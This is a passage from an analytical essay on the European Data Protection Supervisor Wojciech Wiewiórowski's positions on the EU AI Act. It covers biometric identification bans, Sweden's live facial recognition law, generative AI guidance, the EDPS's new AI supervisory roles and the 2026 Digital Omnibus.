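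The Council widened the police exceptions and Parliament removed them, according to Bird & Bird's *Biometrics under the EU AI Act*. Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 was close to what Wiewiórowski had asked for. It banned live identification in public outright and allowed searches of recordings only for serious crimes and with a judge's authorisation, as Pingen set out in *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act* (2023).

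### "Benchmark" rather than "leader"

A month later, on 13 July, an interviewer asked him whether the Act would hurt European business. In the transcript, Confrontations Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor* (2023), he mentioned claims that no AI model on the market seemed to comply fully with the draft. He said people had made similarly dire predictions about data protection law in 1995 and 2016, although that law could give some companies a competitive advantage. He therefore doubted that the Act's effect would be purely negative, but he did not dismiss the worries of companies and researchers. His comparison is a reason to distrust confident predictions of harm, but it is not much evidence of a gain, because he gave no figures and named no company that had benefited.

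He also disliked the idea of the EU as a global "leader" in regulation. He thought this implied that whoever regulates the most wins, and he gave China as an example of a system nobody should want to resemble. He preferred "benchmark", meaning a standard that other countries need not copy but should have a reason to depart from. He thought the Act could become one, partly because 27 governments had examined it from many angles.

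### What the final Act adopted

The EDPS (2023) repeated its demands on 24 October, when it published Opinion 44/2023 on its own initiative. Wiewiórowski again called for a ban on AI that poses "unacceptable risks", and the press release once more listed automated recognition in public and biometric categorisation. In the December deal, Parliament gave up its outright ban on live identification.

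| Wiewiórowski's and the joint opinion's demands | The AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| Ban live biometric identification in public, whoever uses it | Bans it only for law enforcement, with three exceptions |
| Ban identification from recordings too | Allows it as high-risk; police generally need authorisation to search for a suspect |
| Ban large-scale identification online | Has no such ban, but forbids building face databases by indiscriminate scraping |
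| Ban all social scoring | Bans it for companies and authorities alike, if it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Ban biometric categorisation | Bans inferring race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation; does not list gender |
| Ban emotion recognition, with exceptions such as health and research | Bans it only at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
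| Ban predictions that a person will offend | Bans them if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Ban AI polygraphs | Allows them as high-risk |
| Apply the Act to migration databases at once | Gives older systems until the end of 2030 |
| Cover international police cooperation | Keeps the exclusion if the foreign partner offers adequate safeguards |

Wiewiórowski had the most success on social scoring, where the Act now covers companies. On migration databases, he had wanted the rules to apply "immediately" but got a deadline in place of an open-ended exemption. AI components in use before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030, according to *Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and the prohibitions in Article 5 apply to them in the meantime. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a scholarly chapter, notes that the Act ended up with more prohibitions than the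 Commission had proposed, and it mentions the EDPS among many institutions and campaign groups active in the debate. Because so many of them asked for similar things, nobody can tell how much of the result was due to him.

Wiewiórowski did not get a ban on live identification, but the final Act allows it for fewer crimes than the 2021 draft did. The police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes. The draft covered 32 types of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final list has 16, and the maximum must be at least four years, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*.

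Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it, and a country may refuse or set stricter limits. They may search only for a specific person, within limits of time and place. They must assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system, and get permission for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without permission if they request it within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. They must also report each use to the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority, and nobody may make a decision that harms a person based solely on a match.

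These restrictions seriously limit whom the police can look for, but the system still has to scan the faces of everyone else in the station, which was Wiewiórowski's objection. Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* called the result only an "in-principle prohibition". A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

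### Sweden's live facial recognition

The Swedish government announced in June 2024 that it wanted to connect live facial recognition to public surveillance cameras. Wiewiórowski discussed the plan in a keynote in Karlstad, Sweden, on 4 September (Wiewiórowski, 2024, *Annual Privacy Forum 2024*). He recalled the "concerns" in the joint opinion, called a thorough risk assessment crucial, and said that strong safeguards must follow. He expected the system to be an "early test" of the AI Act and a reference for other member states.

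He asked for strong safeguards and did not repeat the call for a ban, although eighteen months earlier he had said that sufficient safeguards were impossible. This was most likely because the law had changed in between and he had become a supervisor under it. But the Act permits the exceptions and does not require them, so he could still have urged Sweden not to use them.

Sweden's parliament went ahead and approved police use of live facial recognition in May 2026, and the law has been in force since 1 July. Gang violence was the main reason. Shootings had killed 23 bystanders and wounded 30 in three years, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*.

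On paper, the law contains much of what Wiewiórowski had asked for in Karlstad. *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026) requires the police to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Each search must be "absolutely necessary" and proportionate, and the permit must name the person, the purpose, the area and the period, which cannot exceed a month. The law doesn't limit how many permits can run at once, so several could keep the same cameras in use all year, as the joint opinion had predicted.

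A court decides on permits for criminal investigations, but a prosecutor decides when the police want to prevent a crime or enforce a sentence. Gräsberg reported in *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2026) that the Swedish Bar Association opposed the prosecutor's role and objected to the absence of a public representative, a lawyer who speaks for privacy interests when a court considers secret surveillance. The police must notify people they identify or locate in a criminal investigation, but they can delay this, and they may never have to do it if secrecy still applies after 18 months. The law does not require them to notify passers-by whose faces the system scans without finding a match.

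According to Gräsberg, police in southern Sweden planned in August 2026 to start in Malmö that autumn, hoping to catch more contract killers. No use seems to have become public by early December. The government has also consulted on letting police and customs identify people from recordings, in the Regeringskansliet's *Remiss av promemorian Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering* (2025).

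Other countries are also moving towards live facial recognition, though not necessarily because of Sweden. McConvey reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026) that Italy had switched it on by 1 October 2026. Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* reports that the Bundestag voted in July to let the federal police use it in certain emergencies, but that the vote was not final because too many members had already gone home.

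## 2023 to 2026: generative AI and who should regulate AI

Wiewiórowski began commenting on ChatGPT while Parliament and the Council were still arguing over cameras. In April 2023 he told Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review, for *A Cambridge Analytica-style scandal for AI is coming*, that another scandal like Cambridge Analytica was only a matter of time. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the Facebook data of tens of millions of people, largely through a personality quiz, and used it to profile voters. Wiewiórowski thought the worst breach was that data supposedly collected for research was used for politics.

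Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, raises a similar problem. Developers train it largely on material copied from the internet. Someone who described their divorce on a forum in 2012 wanted advice and did not expect the post to help a company build a chatbot. The comparison with Cambridge Analytica is weaker on harm, because that company wanted to influence particular voters, while a developer mostly wants examples of how people write. The prediction also had no date, which makes it hard to test.

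By July he sounded calmer, and in the interview with Confrontations Europe he said there had been no recent revolution in AI. He said that tools scientists and big technology companies had used five or six years earlier had reached everyone else in 2022. He thought "threats" might be too strong a word for the resulting problems. He declined to discuss the singularity, the idea that machines will surpass human intelligence, because it was outside a data protection commissioner's remit. He preferred practical questions, such as what legal ground an organisation has for using personal data in an AI system.

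Wiewiórowski was right that language models existed before ChatGPT, but he understated the technical change. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, and it could do very little of what GPT-4 could do by the spring of 2023. This hardly affects his legal point, since a developer needs a legal ground for its training data however capable the model is.

In the same interview he noted that some in the industry openly questioned purpose limitation (using data only for the stated purpose) and data minimisation. They argue that deleting data destroys something that may prove useful later. Generative AI is probably their best example, because nobody can say in advance which texts a model will need. Wiewiórowski replied only that he "may not fully endorse" this view.

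### Technical remedies and the EDPS guidance

In his September 2024 keynote in Karlstad, Wiewiórowski discussed technical ways to protect people's data, including differential privacy, which adds random noise to a calculation so that the result hardly depends on any one person. In the standard definition, adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>. A smaller ε means more privacy but usually a less accurate result. He also mentioned homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, and secure multi-party computation, which could let several hospitals calculate a joint statistic without showing each other their patients' files.

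He called machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, "a promising approach". This could help with erasure requests, because a model, unlike a database, has no separate row for each person that a company could delete. He also recommended work on AI alignment, which he described as designing systems to match human values and respect fundamental rights.

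Wiewiórowski warned that privacy tools would help only if they were mature, standardised and widely used. He also said that people too often try to solve "problems that we should not have created". That applies to unlearning, since nobody has to remove data that the developer never collected. Alignment does not solve the problem of collection either, because a chatbot may refuse to reveal anyone's address even though its developer had no right to the data behind it.

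The EDPS published its first guidance on generative AI for the EU institutions in June 2024 and revised it in October 2025. The guidance allows institutions to use these systems if they comply with the EUDPR. They should not simply accept a developer's assurance that a model contains no personal data. They need a legal ground for each stage at which they process such data, an impact assessment where the risk is high, and a way to handle requests for access or erasure. The revision added a checklist and more help in determining who is responsible when an institution uses a supplier's model. The EDPS issued it as a data protection authority, separately from its work under the AI Act.

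The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a draft released for consultation in July 2026, set out the current position for private developers. Companies often justify scraping by their "legitimate interest", and must then show that the interest is lawful, that they need the data to pursue it, and that people's rights do not outweigh it. The Board advises them to consider synthetic data first, skip websites whose operators clearly object, and filter out certain kinds of data. They may not have to inform each person individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The data protection authorities therefore treat scraping as something to restrict case by case, a much milder position than the comparison with Cambridge Analytica would suggest.

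### The case for data protection authorities

In his March 2023 speech to Benifei's conference, Wiewiórowski said the EDPS was well placed to become a "fully-fledged AI supervisory authority" for the EU institutions. He added that the Italian and French data protection authorities had already created AI departments, and that they and Norway's authority wanted a leading role. But he conceded that the task might be harder at national level.

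On 4 March 2026, Wiewiórowski gave Parliament's working group on the AI Act his fullest account of what these authorities contribute to AI regulation. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026) pointed out that the authorities had been regulating AI through guidance and enforcement before the Act was finished. For instance, Italy's authority temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data in spring 2023. The authorities' powers also cover AI that is not high-risk, such as a streaming service's recommendations.

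Ireland is a good example because so many technology companies have their European headquarters there. In September its Data Protection Commission (2026) reported that its AI work had increased significantly between 2021 and 2025, partly because of generative AI. On 4 December it announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that it had been talking to several global companies about AI agents and model training, and it did not need the AI Act for these talks or for its earlier work.

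His case also rested on independence. In his closing speech at the 2024 CPDP conference, *Devising a trajectory towards a just and fair future*, Wiewiórowski (2024) complained that enforcement of the AI rules would lack safeguards that data protection law provides, such as the independence of the supervisor. The GDPR requires supervisors to be completely independent of government. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but leaves governments more freedom to give the work to an agency close to a ministry.

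A regulator's independence matters most when the state itself uses the AI, and much less for a faulty medical device. An agency that answers to the interior minister is badly placed to stop the police from using a system the minister wants. The Act partly follows this logic. Member states must choose a data protection authority, or a body that meets the same conditions, to supervise certain high-risk uses in areas such as border management and justice.

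#### "Internal market legislation"

In his 2024 speech, Wiewiórowski said the conference's recent change of name to CPDP.ai had caused him "a sort of inner crisis", and he insisted that data protection would not dissolve into AI. He described the AI Act as internal market legislation for selling AI systems, without "any serious answers" on how to protect fundamental rights.

That criticism is too harsh. The Act bans several practices because they violate rights, and it requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. His criticism of the Act's design was stronger. The Act mostly imposes duties on those who make or use a product and gives the people affected few rights. For example, a rejected job applicant can demand their data under the GDPR but can demand much less under the AI Act.

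He also worried about the growing number of EU laws that are labelled "without prejudice" to the GDPR but add exceptions to it. His example was the European Health Data Space. It lets people opt out of having their health records reused for purposes such as research, but national governments can override the opt-out in some cases.

Wiewiórowski saw three possible futures for data protection. The GDPR and its enforcement might stay as they were, with data protection authorities trying to keep other regulators from taking over their work. The law might stay the same while the authorities began to cooperate as equals with AI and competition regulators. Or lawmakers might revise the GDPR and combine the EU's many data laws into a coherent whole, at the risk of weakening people's protection. He did not say which he preferred. The EDPB and the Commission have since agreed to write joint guidelines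 on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, which is closest to the second future. But the Commission has also proposed revising the GDPR.

#### The lost vote

Wiewiórowski did not get the status he wanted for his office, the EDPS. The Commission's draft had given the EDPS a vote on the European AI Board, where national representatives coordinate how they apply the Act. In March 2023, a draft report in Parliament proposed removing that vote. He said he could not understand this, since the same report would make the EDPS a full supervisory authority.

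Under the final Act, the EDPS attends the Board as an observer. This is defensible because the Board represents the member states and the EDPS supervises none of their markets, but the EDPS has to enforce rules that the Board helps to interpret. Being only an observer seems a modest loss in practice, because the Board mainly advises and the EDPS takes part in several of its sub-groups, including those on prohibited practices and law enforcement. The EDPS is also a full member of the group in which market surveillance authorities cooperate.

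### Why governments chose other bodies

Many early commentators thought that by choosing the EDPS as AI regulator for the EU institutions, lawmakers were suggesting that member states should choose their own data protection authorities. Several did, at least for some tasks, but others chose other bodies. Wiewiórowski told the working group that governments had various reasons, the most important being the scope of "the market".

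He did not elaborate, but the point is strong. The AI Act covers lifts, medical devices and credit scoring. An inspector may have to judge whether the software in a lift fails safely, which may involve no personal data. Wiewiórowski had acknowledged in Karlstad that some AI may not process personal data, such as control systems for critical infrastructure and autonomous vehicles. A national data protection authority would have to learn product safety almost from scratch, while existing product inspectors would have to learn about fundamental rights.

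Slovenia divided the work among several authorities under the Act, including the communications agency, the Information Commissioner (its data protection authority) and the central bank (Kovač, Babšek and Aristovnik, 2025). Including the central bank is an advantage for credit scoring, which it understands better than most privacy lawyers do. Italy's AI law of September 2025 gave the main roles to its digital and cybersecurity agencies, although its data protection authority had been preparing since at least early 2023.

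The EDPS is a weak precedent for any of them. It supervises around 80 public bodies that rarely sell anything, so it has hardly any market to monitor. Its experience can show whether a data protection authority can learn the AI Act's procedures, but not whether such an authority could inspect the machinery industry.

Data protection authorities that were not chosen to regulate AI keep all their GDPR powers. Market surveillance authorities must tell them about serious incidents and involve them when developers use personal data to test a system under supervision in a regulatory sandbox. Data protection authorities can also ask for information about high-risk systems. The choice of a different regulator is therefore less of a defeat for Wiewiórowski than it appears, but a company selling recruitment software may have to deal with two authorities.

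### The EDPS's four roles and first results

Wiewiórowski told the working group that the EDPS has four roles. It is the EU institutions' market surveillance authority and the notified body for their high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. It remains their data protection authority, and it must obey the AI Act whenever it uses AI.

Suppose an EU agency wants software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act side of the EDPS would check the technical documentation, the training data and whether staff can overrule the ranking. The data protection side would check whether the agency has a legal ground for using the applicants' data and needs that much of it. The AI Act would forbid the agency from inferring applicants' emotions from video interviews, because the ban on emotion recognition at work covers recruitment.

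The EDPS can fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to €750,000 for other breaches of the Act. These caps are well above those in the EUDPR but far below the €35 million or 7% of turnover that a company risks for a prohibited practice. As market surveillance authority, the EDPS can also inspect without notice and order an institution to withdraw a system.

So far the EDPS has mostly been preparing to supervise AI. In 2025 it asked the EU institutions to list AI systems that might be high-risk. *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration*, its plan for 2026 and 2027, reports that the survey found more than 100 systems in use or under development. The high-risk uses were concentrated in recruitment and employment and in policing, borders and justice. Generative AI was a dominant technology, and some institutions have since been exploring AI agents,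 which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. The survey was voluntary, so the real number of systems is probably higher, and the plan refers to "hundreds" to supervise.

Before the Act's bans took effect in February 2025, the EDPS also wrote to the institutions, asking them to check whether they were using any prohibited AI, stop immediately if they were, and report back. They reported none. Wiewiórowski said he was pleased, but their replies are weak evidence that no prohibited AI was in use, because the institutions were judging themselves and had an incentive to read the bans narrowly, and an inspection would tell him more. He described the letter as part of a "soft approach" to enforcement. EDPS staff have also made study visits to Frontex and Europol.

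The third result is a sandbox pilot, which the EDPS launched in 2025. The Act allows the EDPS to run a sandbox but does not require it. Wiewiórowski said the pilot was partly meant to test whether his office had the technical and human resources to run a proper one.

In May 2026, Wiewiórowski told Parliament's civil liberties committee that complaints to the EDPS had risen from 555 in 2024 to 2,725 in 2025, an increase he linked to AI-based tools, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. Only 133 were admissible, and most of the rest were about companies or national authorities that the EDPS does not supervise. Perhaps people are using chatbots to draft complaints and sending them to the wrong office. Even inadmissible complaints have to be read, so the increase raises a concern about resources.

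### Can one office do both jobs?

The EDPS now describes itself as the EU's "independent data protection and AI authority", and these two roles can conflict. The AI Act is meant to promote the use of AI as well as protect people from it, while a data protection authority has no duty to promote anything. If an agency admits in the sandbox that it trained a system on data it should have deleted, the AI staff would want to help it fix the problem, while their data protection colleagues might want to open an investigation. If the AI staff pass on what they learned, agencies will be less candid, but if they don't, the EDPS will have known about a breach and done nothing.

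Wiewiórowski responded by separating the staff. In October 2024, the EDPS set up an AI unit under Sonia Perez Romero that is organisationally independent of the data protection side. He also told the working group that the EDPS was considering changing its rules of procedure to settle when one side may see the other's information. The EDPS has formally listed itself, in its role as data protection authority, among the three bodies that may request information from it as market surveillance authority.

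This solves part of the problem, because separate staff can keep files confidential and give independent advice. But both sides still answer to the same Supervisor, who has to decide when they disagree. A single Supervisor also has an advantage, since he can at least make sure that an institution does not receive two contradictory orders. In 2020 the EDPS worried that an AI assessment and a data protection assessment might reach opposite conclusions about the same software.

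The conflict between certifying and policing is harder to defend. If the EDPS approves a face recognition system as notified body and the system later misidentifies people, the EDPS has to investigate its own approved product as market surveillance authority. The 2026–2027 plan admits that this combination "poses additional challenges" and promises functional separation "when required". Requiring separation from the start would be safer. Wiewiórowski's office may also have to certify uses of biometrics that he had wanted to ban.

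### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. In their joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EDPS and the EDPB supported simpler rules in principle but objected to several proposals and were concerned about the plan to postpone parts of the Act.

The Commission had wanted to abolish the duty to register systems that fall into a high-risk category but that their providers consider harmless. The two bodies wanted to keep it, because otherwise a provider could exempt itself without anyone noticing. They also wanted organisations to keep their duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, rather than have it replaced by a task for governments and the Commission. They asked lawmakers to keep the standard of strict necessity for using sensitive data in bias tests.

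They got much of this in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July. It keeps the registration duty in a shorter form and lets organisations use sensitive data only where "strictly necessary". Organisations must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee a particular level.

The opinion also defended the EDPS's role as supervisor of the AI systems used by EU institutions. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, a part of the Commission, more power over AI systems built on general-purpose models. The two bodies wanted lawmakers to make clear that this power did not cover EU institutions' systems, and the final text does so. Without that exception, the Commission could have ended up supervising some of its own AI. The Commission still supervises the general-purpose models themselves, so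 the EDPS can tell an institution to stop using a chatbot but has to leave the underlying model to the Commission, which is one of the institutions it oversees.

This division matters more as the institutions buy more of their AI. Presenting his annual report on 7 May 2026, Wiewiórowski said the institutions tended not to build their own tools and relied increasingly on generative AI and products already on the market (Schröter, 2026, *AI, the European Data Protection Supervisor*). The same day, Parliament and the Council had reached their deal on the Omnibus, which included the postponement and a ban on AI for making sexual images of people without their consent. He said he could not be happy about the postponement, but accepted that there were "genuine changes that needed to be made".

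The regulation attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards and partly to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. The second reason gives some support to Wiewiórowski's position, because every member state already had a working data protection authority. But no authority could have supplied the missing standards, so choosing data protection authorities would probably not have kept the original date of August 2026. The high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment and border control now apply from 2 December 2027, in the last month of the EDPS's two-year plan for supervising them.
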